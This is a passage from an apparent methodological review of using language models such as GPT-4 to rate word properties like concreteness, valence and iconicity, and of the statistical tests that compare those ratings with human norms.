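If no prompt gives good enough ratings, the researcher can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on human ratings. The model predicts the rating of a word, and the training program compares the prediction with the human rating and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The researcher then tests the model on words left out of the training, since it may have memorised the ratings it was trained on.

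In their 2026 guide, Conde and colleagues describe a study in which a model estimated the age at which people learn Spanish words. Before fine-tuning, its estimates agreed with human ratings less well than different sets of human ratings agreed with one another. After fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings, its estimates agreed equally well, even for new words. A similar study in English found little improvement from fine-tuning, perhaps because the model had already seen so much English, or the ratings themselves, in training.

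Part of the gain from fine-tuning can come from learning the habits of one group of raters. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on familiarity ratings for 1,500 English words and tested it on another 1,045. They had two sets of human norms for these words. Training on one set raised the rank correlation with that set by .09 or .10, but with the other by only .03 or .04. Training on the average of the two worked best overall and raised the correlation with human ratings from about .8 to about .9.

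A fine-tuned model is also limited by the human data it was trained on. In one set of Spanish ratings, people had put every word learned after the age of 11 into a single category. The model trained on these ratings rated all late-learned words as learned at age 10 or 11.

### When the model changes or disappears

Many of the models in these studies are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights on its own servers and researchers can only send queries. The company can change such a model without changing its name. Temkit warns that anyone who repeats the experiments with "claude-opus-4-6" may reach an updated model. Companies also withdraw models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 in 2025.

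After a model is withdrawn, researchers can still use its published norms and compare them with new human ratings, but they can't use the model to rate more words. A newer model may not be a good replacement. Conde and colleagues got worse ratings from GPT-4.5 than from the older and cheaper GPT-4o. They advise researchers to record the exact version, such as "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", along with the prompt and settings, and to keep a dated copy of the ratings. They also recommend comparing the model's ratings with human ratings every time, even when rerunning a program that worked well before.

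Open-weight models offer more protection, because researchers can download the weights and keep them. However, these models may be less accurate. In the familiarity tests, Llama 3.1-8B's best correlation with human ratings was .20 below GPT-4o-mini's, though fine-tuning closed most of the gap. Both models date from 2024, so the difference may not hold for newer ones. Conde and colleagues recommend an open model whenever its ratings agree with people's well enough for the purpose.

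## How to tell whether a model is as good as a human rater

How closely a model's ratings need to match people's depends on how closely people agree with one another. A correlation of 0.6 with the average human rating may be impressive if any two people barely agree on the property being rated, but poor if nearly everyone gives the same answer.

### Leave-one-out agreement

The usual human benchmark is leave-one-out agreement. Suppose ten people have rated the same hundred words. The researcher averages nine people's ratings of each word and correlates those averages with the ratings of the tenth person, Anna. The researcher leaves Anna's ratings out of the averages because they would otherwise correlate partly with themselves. The researcher then repeats this for each of the other nine people and takes the mean of the ten correlations.

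Researchers can then compare this figure with the model's correlation with the human average. Trott had the benchmark for six sets of ratings, and GPT-4 did at least as well as the typical person on five. When the task was to rate how related a word's meanings are in two sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", GPT-4's correlation was 0.82 and the typical person's was 0.79.

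A language model can agree with people better than they agree with each other. One person's rating of a word reflects both a view that most people share and things peculiar to that person, such as a childhood memory, a misreading or a slip of the finger. These peculiarities lower the person's correlation with other raters, but they mostly cancel out in an average of many people. A model can therefore reach higher agreement by giving roughly the average answer, even if it has no information about words that the person lacks.

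### How many people a model is worth

A short calculation shows how much averaging helps. Suppose each rating is the sum of a shared value, which is the average that an unlimited number of raters would give, and a personal deviation unrelated to anyone else's. Set the variance of one person's ratings to 1. If any two people's ratings correlate at ρ (the Greek letter rho), the shared values account for ρ of that variance and the personal deviations for 1 − ρ. Averaging k people leaves the shared values unchanged and divides the variance of the deviations by k. The correlation between the k-person average and the true average is then

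√[kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

With ρ = 0.3, the formula gives these values:

| People averaged | Correlation with the true average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.96 |

A model that correlates at 0.80 with the true average is worth slightly more than four people here, and five people beat it.

The same raters can also yield very different figures for "human agreement", depending on what is compared. If two individual raters correlate at ρ = 0.30, one rater correlates with the true average at 0.55, and the average of ten raters correlates with the average of another ten at 0.81. A claim that a model exceeds human agreement is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these figures the model exceeded.

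Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, directly measured how many human raters it takes to outperform GPT-4. New raters, recruited through the website Prolific, rated items from published norms under much the same instructions as the original raters. Trott averaged the ratings of random groups of one person, two people and so on, to find the smallest group whose average correlated better with the published norms than GPT-4's ratings did. The figures below are rank correlations.

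| Task | Typical person | GPT-4 | People needed to beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness of a word's meanings in two sentences | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Concreteness of a word in context | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Iconicity | 0.37 | 0.60 | 5 to 8, depending on the comparison |
| Valence (how positive or negative a word is) in context | 0.55 | 0.75 | 11 |

GPT-4's ratings correlated least with human ratings on iconicity. Even so, it took a larger group of human raters to beat GPT-4 on iconicity than on relatedness or concreteness, because individual raters agreed poorly with each other about iconicity.

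With the typical person's correlation, the formula predicts about 2, 3, 4 and 3. Valence is the exception, but the 11 is best treated as a loose estimate. After exclusions, 142 people remained for 17 word lists, or about eight per list, so only lists with at least eleven people could supply groups of that size. The results also depended on the type of correlation. With the ordinary correlation instead of the rank correlation, no group beat GPT-4 on valence, and GPT-4 was no better than a typical person on relatedness.

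GPT-4 would have had an unfair advantage if the published norms had been in its training data. That can't explain the iconicity result, because the version Trott used had training data up to September 2021 and the iconicity norms came out in 2023.

Dillion and colleagues had suggested that a model's answers might indirectly capture millions of minds. Trott's estimates of how many people a model can match are much smaller, perhaps because a model's errors don't cancel out as people's do. For example, GPT-4 rated opposites such as "win" and "defeat" as more similar than people did, and asking it again would probably produce the same error. A model that matches four people therefore matches them only in its correlation. A researcher can improve on the four people's ratings by adding a fifth person, but has no second GPT-4 with different errors to add.

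### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model is as good as a human rater. The test requires at least three people and the model to rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

1. Leave out one person, Anna.
2. For each item, measure how far Anna's rating is from the other people's ratings, and how far the model's rating is from them.
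3. Find the share of items on which the model is at least as close as Anna, and the share on which Anna is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Anna's share minus an allowance for cost.
5. Repeat this for every other person, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Pass the model if it beats at least half of the people.

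Suppose Anna rates an item 5, Ben rates it 2, and Cara and the model both rate it 3. The distance in step 2 is the square root of the average squared difference. The model's distance from Ben and Cara is √[(1² + 0²)/2] = 0.71, and Anna's distance is √[(3² + 2²)/2] = 2.55, so the model is closer to them on this item.

The allowance, written ε, reflects the fact that people cost more than models, so a model may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test statistic is

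t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

where d is Anna's share minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and n is the number of items.

The choice of ε can change the result even when the ratings are the same. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model is at least as close as Anna on 70 and Anna is at least as close as the model on 75. Then d is 0.05 and s is about 0.74. To beat Anna at the usual 5 per cent level, the model needs a t below about −1.66. It fails if she is a crowd worker (t = −0.67) but succeeds if she is an expert (t = −2.02), at least before the correction in step 5.

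Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets. The results depended heavily on the task. For photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. In the dataset closest to psychologists' word ratings, eight crowd workers judged how two associated words are related. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each beat half of the workers, the minimum for a pass.

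Other researchers have begun to rely on the test. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) cites it to justify having Gemini 3 Flash score other models' answers.

For norms, however, the test is too lenient, because it compares the model with one person at a time. In the example where ρ is 0.3, one person reaches 0.55 and a ten-person norm reaches 0.90. A model only slightly better than one person could pass, but nobody would publish norms based on a single rater. The test suits a researcher who would otherwise hire one more rater, but someone who wants to replace a whole set of norms should estimate how many human raters it would take to match the model.

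### When different people rate different items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens in large norming studies. For example, Brysbaert and colleagues' raters each saw only a small part of the full word list. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version of the test without this requirement. Eleven of the twenty datasets it used could not have met the original requirement.

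Their software draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings for each. It calculates how well the three ratings agree, then replaces one of them with the model's rating and calculates the agreement again. Omar and colleagues repeated this 300 times. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The model passes if, in at least 95 per cent of the draws, replacing the human rating lowers agreement by less than an allowed amount.

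The allowance no longer depends on whether the raters are experts. With three ratings per item, it is

0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

so the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If people agree at 0.9, agreement may fall by 0.01, and if they agree at 0.6, it may fall by 0.04.

The test is too easy to pass when human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

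They ran 18 models on the datasets, which included text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason before answering, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting technique, but no model passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness. On loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, and replacing one person with even the best model lowered it to 0.61. Models that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100 to pass.

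One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for a task with correct answers, though ratings of concreteness or iconicity can't be checked this way.

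A model can also pass overall while agreeing poorly with a particular group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When the researchers tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four models failed among Latinx raters.

### The danger of trying many settings

The number of passes rose from 71 to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from up to five prompting techniques. Some of the increase may be real, but a model is also more likely to pass by luck when it has more attempts.

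A much larger search shows how misleading the best result can be. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used many different prompts to have 15 open-weight models grade 631 answers by German students of economics, medicine and related subjects. The grading covered 103 criteria, such as whether an answer reached a clear conclusion. They ran the Alternative Annotator Test on each combination of model and prompt for each criterion. Of the 5,787 results, 2,423 (42 per cent) were passes. Counting only the best result for each criterion raises the pass rate to 87 per cent (90 of 103).

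A model and prompt picked at random would pass on a criterion roughly 42 per cent of the time, while at least one of about 56 combinations of model and prompt passed 87 per cent of the time. A teacher who took 87 per cent as the success rate of a single grading program would greatly overestimate how often it passes.

Luck could produce many of the best results in a search this large. Suppose none of the 56 combinations was good enough on some criterion, but each had a 5 per cent chance of passing anyway. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 94 per cent. The true chance is lower because combinations that share a model or a prompt tend to pass or fail together. Luck can't explain a pass rate of 42 per cent, but it could explain a single pass on a difficult criterion. Baumartz and colleagues describe their best-case figures as an upper bound and say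 that validation against human ratings is still necessary.

They also found that models could more easily match people on tasks where people agreed less. When human graders judged whether answers about energy-saving "nudges" reached a conclusion, their agreement was 0.035, far below the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend.

The remedy, as when choosing a prompt, is to run the final test on human ratings set aside beforehand.

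### The right order but the wrong numbers

A model's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings even if they span a narrower range or are all too high or too low by the same amount. Here are invented ratings of how dangerous four animals are, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Animal | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Goose | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Wild boar | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
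| Tiger | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

Both models' ratings have a correlation of 1 with people's ratings, and both are off by 1 point on average. Model A rates every animal a point too high, while Model B's ratings span only a third of the range of people's ratings. A psychologist who wants animals rated above 5 would select only the tiger using people's ratings, the tiger and the boar using Model A's, and none using Model B's.

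Model A's error does no harm if the psychologist only compares the model's ratings with one another, but it matters if those ratings are used to extend a set of human norms, because an animal that the model rated will seem more dangerous than an equally dangerous one that people rated. Model B's error makes every difference between animals look too small.

Something similar happens with real ratings. In *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) studied a creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. They had three models score 49,391 answers that human raters had already scored. The models' scores correlated substantially with the human ones but had a different distribution. The researchers asked GPT-4 for scores from 10 to 50 to encourage fine distinctions, but it mostly used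 10, 15, 20, 30, 35 and 50. OCSAI, a model trained to score creativity, gave 37.8 per cent of the German answers the same score, 2.3 out of 5. Such scores can't separate the many answers that share a value, even if they correlate well with human scores overall.

Closeness to people's ratings can also mislead. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts rated summaries. A small Mistral model correlated with the experts at only 0.12, yet on average it was at least as close to the other experts as the left-out expert was on 62 per cent of items. GPT-4o correlated at 0.54 but did so on only 48 per cent. Calderon and colleagues attribute this mismatch partly to an uneven distribution of ratings. If most summaries get similar marks, a model can stay close to the experts by always giving the usual mark, without telling good summaries from bad.

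A researcher should report the average error and the spread of the model's ratings along with the correlation. Plotting the model's ratings against people's also helps, since a shifted or compressed scale is easy to see on a graph.

### Is a correlation below 0.7 too low?

Conde and colleagues suggest that model ratings are of little use for replacing human data if their correlation with human ratings is below about 0.7. But how good a correlation of 0.7 is depends on how well people agree. If two raters typically correlate at 0.3, a model at 0.7 is slightly better than the average of two people. If they correlate at 0.6, a single rater reaches 0.77 and is better than the model. If they correlate at only 0.14, roughly the level that Trott's iconicity figures imply, the model is about as good as the average of six people. A researcher who followed the 0.7 rule would reject GPT-4's iconicity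 ratings, although it took at least five people to beat them, and accept its relatedness ratings, although two people were enough to beat those.

Noise in the human norms also limits how high the correlation can go. If two raters correlate at 0.1 and the norms average ten people, even a model that gave the true average for every word would correlate with the norms at only 0.73. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the observed correlation by the maximum possible. If the maximum is 0.90, an observed 0.65 becomes 0.72.

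The correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings also depends on the items chosen. Most models can rate "table" as more concrete than "justice", so a list that ranges from very abstract to very concrete words tends to produce a high correlation. With a list of fifty pieces of furniture, errors of the same size would produce a much lower correlation. A researcher who needs fine distinctions among similar items should test the model on similar items.

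The rule is still a sensible warning for norms of properties on which people agree moderately well, since few psychologists would trust norms from two raters. It works less well as a pass mark, because a model can reach a correlation above 0.7 and still compress the scale. Accuracy also varies so much between properties that a model's good result for concreteness is little evidence that it will be accurate for smell.

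### Are the human raters still human?

All these comparisons assume that the human ratings came from people, but paid raters can now use language models. Trott cites Veselovsky and colleagues as a reason for concern about data quality on some crowd-work sites. In 2023, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers who summarised medical abstracts for them had used a language model.

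Choosing a number takes much less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less reason to cheat. Trott's raters typically took about seven seconds per item, and copying each word into a chatbot would have slowed most of them down. But a program that operates the web browser can complete the task without the rater's help, so the 2023 estimate is a poor guide to ratings collected now.

The usual checks for careless raters may not catch someone who secretly uses a language model. Trott removed people who failed a simple attention check or whose ratings correlated below 0.1 with the published norms. If a rater had used GPT-4 for the concreteness task, their ratings would have correlated with the norms at about 0.80, higher than those of roughly 70 per cent of the real raters.

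Even a few such raters could make a poor model look good. Suppose ten people rate a list, any two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, and a model's ratings correlate at 0.6 with the true average. The model would then correlate at about 0.54 with the ten-person average. Now suppose three of the ten copy their answers from that model, and that its ratings vary about as much as one person's. The model's correlation with the average rises to about 0.81. It now comfortably passes Conde and colleagues' rule, which it failed before, although its ratings haven't changed. Agreement among the raters also rises, because the three who copied agree perfectly.

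Human ratings collected since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 may come partly from models. Older norms are much less likely to have this problem, but they have had longer to enter models' training data. A researcher can avoid both problems by having people rate new items in a supervised room. About a hundred items are often enough for either of the two tests.

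## Ratings of word meaning and their uneven accuracy

A model's ratings can match people's closely on one property of a word and poorly on another. Trott published GPT-4's ratings on 24 dimensions in January 2024, and their rank correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.39 to 0.86.

The human ratings came from six datasets. Two contain judgements of how similar two words are in meaning, one for 999 pairs of various kinds and the other for 3,500 pairs of verbs. The third contains judgements of how related an ambiguous word's meanings are in 672 pairs of sentences. The fourth covers the iconicity of 14,776 words, and the fifth covers the senses and body parts that people associate with 112 words, each in four different sentences. For the sixth, Trott took from the Glasgow Norms the ratings of 379 ambiguous words that people had seen with a note on the intended meaning, such as "bow (ribbon)"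 and "bow (ship)". GPT-4 rated one item at a time at temperature 0, with almost the same instructions as people.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity (999 pairs) | How alike two words are in meaning | 0.86 |
| Concreteness | How far the senses or action give access to the meaning | 0.81 |
| Valence | How positive or negative the word is | 0.76 |
| Arousal | How exciting or calming it is | 0.66 |
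| Iconicity | How much its form resembles its meaning | 0.59 |
| Gender association | How masculine or feminine it is | 0.47 |
| Dominance | How much in control it makes one feel | 0.39 |

The other four Glasgow dimensions, which include familiarity and the age at which people learn a word, had values between 0.69 and 0.74. The values for individual senses and body parts were between 0.45 and 0.75.

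GPT-4's iconicity ratings are better than their correlation of 0.59 makes them look. An older set of human iconicity ratings correlates with the newer set Trott used at only 0.48 when raters heard the words and 0.55 when they read them. GPT-4's ratings agreed with each human set better than the two sets agreed with each other, with ordinary correlations of 0.53 and 0.58 with the older set and 0.63 with the newer one.

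Trott had no figures for how well individual people agree on the Glasgow dimensions, so it is unclear how much of the low result for dominance is due to GPT-4 and how much to the raters. Human disagreement may better explain the result for arousal. In *VIBE* (2026), which deals with passages of text, people agreed with one another at 0.80 on valence and 0.70 on dominance, but only 0.50 on arousal.

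### Opposites, concrete things and double meanings

Trott also found that GPT-4 overrated the similarity of opposite verbs by 2.53 points on average. It also overrated pairs such as "reap" and "sow", which are related but not strict opposites, and "husband" and "wife". The verb pairs were the only set on which GPT-4 fell short of the human benchmark.

*What can language models tell us about human cognition* (Connell and Lynott, 2024) describes a kind of learning that could lead models to rate opposites as similar. In "she has brown eyes" and "he has blue eyes", the words "brown" and "blue" occupy the same position, so a model trained on such sentences learns to connect them. Opposites very often share positions, since prices can rise or fall and a team can win or lose. If a model's similarity ratings depend partly on shared positions, it will rate "rise" and "fall" as similar.

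GPT-4's errors were also larger for pairs of concrete words than for pairs of abstract ones, which is compatible with its good concreteness ratings. A model only has to place "cup" among physical things to rate it as concrete, but rating how similar a cup is to a bowl also requires weighing their shapes and uses, which people know from handling them.

The third pattern was that GPT-4 overestimated how related the different meanings of a word are. It rated the meanings of "cape" in "red cape" and "rocky cape" as more related than people did, and likewise "toast" in "toast the strudel" and "toast the host". All twenty of its worst errors on this dataset were overestimates of this kind. In Trott's regression, when GPT-4 gave a pair a 3, the expected human rating was about 3.3 if the word had the same meaning in both contexts and about 2.3 if it had different meanings. A psychologist who used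 GPT-4 to find unrelated meanings for an experiment would therefore reject some pairs that people consider unrelated.

### Words that children learn early

The words that toddlers know are a hard test for a model trained on text, because children learn many of them from things they see and handle. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, took 695 English words from a checklist that parents use to report which words their children say. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 rate the words on 21 dimensions. Each prompt gave the instructions for one dimension, followed by all 695 words in random order, and they averaged the ratings from ten such runs.

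All four models' ratings had rank correlations above 0.82 with human ratings of concreteness and bodily interactiveness (how easily a person can physically interact with the thing a word names). Hagihara and Miyazawa found correlations below 0.48 for iconicity and arousal. They consider valence, social relevance and "babiness" (how strongly people associate a word with babies) weaker but still fairly dependable candidates for model ratings.

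The models did worst on the 111 function words, such as "in", "of" and "because". Averaged over the dimensions, their correlations with human ratings were 0.13 lower for function words than for nouns and 0.21 lower than for verbs and adjectives. People rated "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", but the models gave all four low ratings. On taste, every model gave every function word the same rating, so the correlation is undefined. A model can therefore correlate well with human ratings of concreteness overall and still do badly on a whole class of words.

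The poor result for arousal is harder to explain, because GPT-4o-mini's arousal ratings of German words correlated strongly with people's in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2026). The instructions may be part of the problem. Hagihara and Miyazawa kept close to the original wording, and their arousal norms come from the study in which raters used 1 for excited and 9 for calm. If the model confused the two ends of that scale on some runs, its ratings would correlate poorly with people's.

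A comparison with children's vocabulary makes this explanation more plausible, though it doesn't prove it. Human arousal ratings were almost unrelated to the age at which children learn a word (a correlation of −0.03). Words that GPT-4o rated as more arousing tended to be learned earlier (−0.25), while those that GPT-4o-mini, a model from the same company, rated as more arousing tended to be learned later (+0.25). Human ratings of concreteness had a correlation of −0.29 with age of learning, close to the −0.24 for GPT-4o's.

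### Results from newer models

Accuracy improved most clearly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 on 390 words, using the nine Glasgow dimensions plus humour and social relevance. For the three more advanced models, about half of the correlations with human ratings were above 0.9, and all three outperformed GPT-3.5 by similar margins.

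These figures are much higher than Trott's, but newer models can't be the main reason, because Trott's study also included GPT-4. Kello and colleagues suggest three other possible reasons. They used different words and a higher temperature, and they averaged ten ratings from ten shuffled lists, whereas Trott asked about each item once, by itself. Rerunning the study at temperature 0 changed the correlations by less than 0.01, which leaves the words and the averaging as possible explanations. Trott's items may have been harder, since each was one meaning of an ambiguous word.

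List length may also affect the results. Kello and colleagues used lists of 78 words because preliminary tests had shown that the models could reliably handle 50 to 100. Hagihara and Miyazawa's lists were about nine times as long, which may have made their results worse.

Small models can fail on easy dimensions. In their 2025 comparison of eight models, Conde and colleagues give the example of "bicycle" and "bid", which people rated 6.81 and 3.42 for concreteness on a seven-point scale. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, rated them almost the same, at 4.73 and 4.50, while GPT-4o rated them 7 and 2.96. Across the eight models, agreement with people was generally better on concreteness, valence, arousal, familiarity and imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental image) than on gender association and dominance, and it was lower still for the senses.

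Progress among capable models since 2024 looks modest. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality, social content and time. The table gives each model's average correlation with human ratings.

| Model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 |
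| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.30 |

*The Grounding Gap* gives the human ceiling as about 0.89 in its main text but 0.78 in an appendix. If the lower figure is right, the best models are already very close to the ceiling. They scored about 0.8 when rating social content, but only about 0.6 for space, quantity and time.

In 2026, language models still matched human ratings of arousal and dominance less closely than ratings of valence. *REGARD* (2026) compared fifteen people's ratings of 300 passages with the average ratings of two models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer Qwen3.6-35B. The correlations were 0.85 for valence, 0.57 for arousal and 0.51 for dominance. The models put too much weight on evaluative wording. Phrases that stressed an event's importance raised their arousal ratings, and diplomatic language made their valence ratings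 more positive. They gave a passage about a violent seizure of power a low dominance rating because it framed the event as a crisis.

The choice of model also matters more for some dimensions than for others. Kriegmair and Wulff calculated how much of the variation in ten open-weight models' ratings came from particular models rating particular words differently, beyond a model's general tendency to rate high or low. The share was 4.8 per cent for valence, 22.6 per cent for arousal and 34.0 per cent for gender association. A researcher who replaced one of these models with another would get similar valence ratings but considerably different gender ratings. Averaged over 14 sets of norms, the models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.48 to 0.67.

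### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

One explanation for these differences is that a model rates a dimension well if writers often mention it or if it affects which words they use together. For example, "delightful" appears near "holiday" far more often than near "funeral", so a model can learn a good deal about valence, or how positive a word is, from the words around it. Concreteness also affects which words appear together, because people write about buying, dropping and painting tables but seldom use those verbs with "justice".

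A rival explanation is that the models repeat human ratings from their training data. The Glasgow Norms provide a simple argument against this as a full account. Anyone who downloads the concreteness ratings gets the dominance ratings too, yet GPT-4 reached 0.81 on one and 0.39 on the other. (Concreteness norms are also available from other sources, so the argument isn't conclusive.)

Kello and colleagues tested more directly whether the models were recalling published data. They asked the models to estimate how long people take to read a word aloud, which psychologists have measured and published for decades. If the models were recalling these data, their estimates should have been accurate, but they accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in people's reading times. A formula based on four simple properties, such as a word's length and frequency, accounted for 34 per cent.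 The co-occurrence explanation predicts poor estimates here, because ordinary writing contains little information about differences of a few milliseconds.

Researchers can also predict ratings without asking a language model for them. *Child's play* describes a method that calculates valence from a list of labelled words and data on how words are used together in texts for adults. The results correlated at 0.63 to 0.74 with adults' ratings, so a good part of valence can be recovered from word use alone.

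*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar test based on word associations, the words that come to mind in response to another word. The method predicts a word's rating from the human ratings of the words with the most similar associations, so it works well only for dimensions on which words with similar associations have similar ratings. Here are its correlations with human ratings when the associations came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, beside those for GPT-4's direct ratings in Trott's study.

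| Dimension | Predicted from Claude 3.5 Haiku's associations | GPT-4's direct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Valence | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Arousal | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Dominance | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The two columns come from different words and different types of correlation, so small differences between them mean little. For the first three dimensions, the associations give a good idea of how well a model will do when asked directly. Arousal is also harder to predict when the associations come from people (0.69, compared with 0.86 for both valence and concreteness), so the difficulty isn't unique to language models.

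*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found an even larger difference inside a model. The researchers derived scores for 44,728 words from the model's internal activity, and these correlated with human ratings at up to 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They say this is because how exciting something is depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human raters weren't given a situation either.

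Co-occurrence also explains several of the errors above. Opposites appear in the same positions in sentences. The two meanings of "cape" share a spelling, so a model has to separate them by context. Function words appear next to almost anything, so the words around them reveal little about whether people find "in" more concrete than "of". Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest instead that the models fail on function words because the models have no bodies. That explanation may also hold for "in", which people learn partly by putting things into boxes.

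Dominance is a problem for the explanation. The associations predict it with a correlation of 0.69, and Kello and colleagues mention statistical models based on word use that reach correlations of up to about 0.9 on dimensions including dominance. Yet GPT-4 did badly when Trott asked it to rate dominance directly. The wording of the question may be at fault. Kello and colleagues point out that the instructions don't specify who is dominant. A rater who reads "gun" might imagine holding it or facing it. If the wording is at fault, a clearer definition might draw out information that the texts already contain.

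Gender association fits even less well. Writers reveal it constantly through "he" and "she", so it should be among the easiest dimensions, but GPT-4 reached only 0.47, and the ratings from Kriegmair and Wulff's models differed more on gender than on any other dimension. One possible reason is that most words are close to neutral, so their order depends on very small differences. This would especially affect items like "bow (ship)". Kello and colleagues used other words, and gender was not among their three weakest dimensions. Another possible reason is that developers train their models to avoid stereotypes, which also suppresses associations that human raters report freely. Comparing a model's gender ratings before and after that training would test this.

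A model that rates words well on a dimension may still not use that dimension unless the prompt names it. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, and sorted the answers into four kinds, including social content and feelings. They then compared how often each kind came up for each word in the models' answers and in people's. No model's average correlation with people exceeded about 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The leading models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other inner states. Researchers who need ratings can name the dimension in the prompt, but a model's list is a poor guide to which properties people think of first.

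Iconicity poses the opposite problem, because GPT-4 did better on it than the explanation predicts for a property that depends on how words sound. Dictionaries identify some words as imitations of sounds, and Trott cites evidence that models learn something about how words are spelled. Together, these might be enough for the obvious cases. People, by contrast, said each word aloud before rating it, and Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that adding sound to a model's input might help.

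Access to sound has so far helped only partly. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) tested whether models that accept both audio and text could connect a word's sound with qualities such as sharpness. Their average scores were better than chance on 84 per cent of the qualities for real words that imitate what they mean, and on 68 per cent for invented words, which they can't have memorised. Their answers were still far from people's. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model, came closest to the human ratings, while larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash differed more.

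## Knowledge of the senses and the body

A language model can learn from the words people use around "rose" that roses are pleasant. It is less obvious that it could learn how strongly people experience a rose by smell, or how much throwing involves the arm. Rating these requires sensorimotor knowledge, which is knowledge of how things look, sound, smell, taste and feel, and of which parts of the body people use to act on them.

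### What language can teach

Some researchers think that language records enough about perception for a learner to recover it from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) imagine explorers reaching a planet whose inhabitants have vanished and left only a huge archive of writing. They ask how much the explorers could learn about the inhabitants' perception from the archive.

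The best-known evidence for this view comes from people born blind. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite studies in which people born with little or no sight understand colour concepts much as sighted people do. They can't have learned this by looking, so they probably learned much of it from language. But blind people still have touch, hearing and other senses, which may help them, while a model trained only on text has no senses.

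Other researchers hold that some knowledge needs grounding, a link between words and perception or action. On this view, understanding "flower" partly means drawing on experience of seeing, touching and smelling flowers. Xu and colleagues note that damage to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, can make people worse at processing words for actions. If grounding is necessary, a model's ratings should match human ratings less closely for smell or hand movements than for valence.

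### Four models and 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues tested this prediction with two sets of human norms. From the Glasgow Norms they took seven dimensions that are not about a particular sense or movement, such as valence, arousal and concreteness. The other dimensions came from the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, for which people rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience a word through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, which covers sensations inside the body such as hunger. The two sets share 4,442 words.

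The researchers tested the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When they used the original wording, about how strongly "you" experience a word, the model responded that it had no body, so they asked how strongly human beings experience it.

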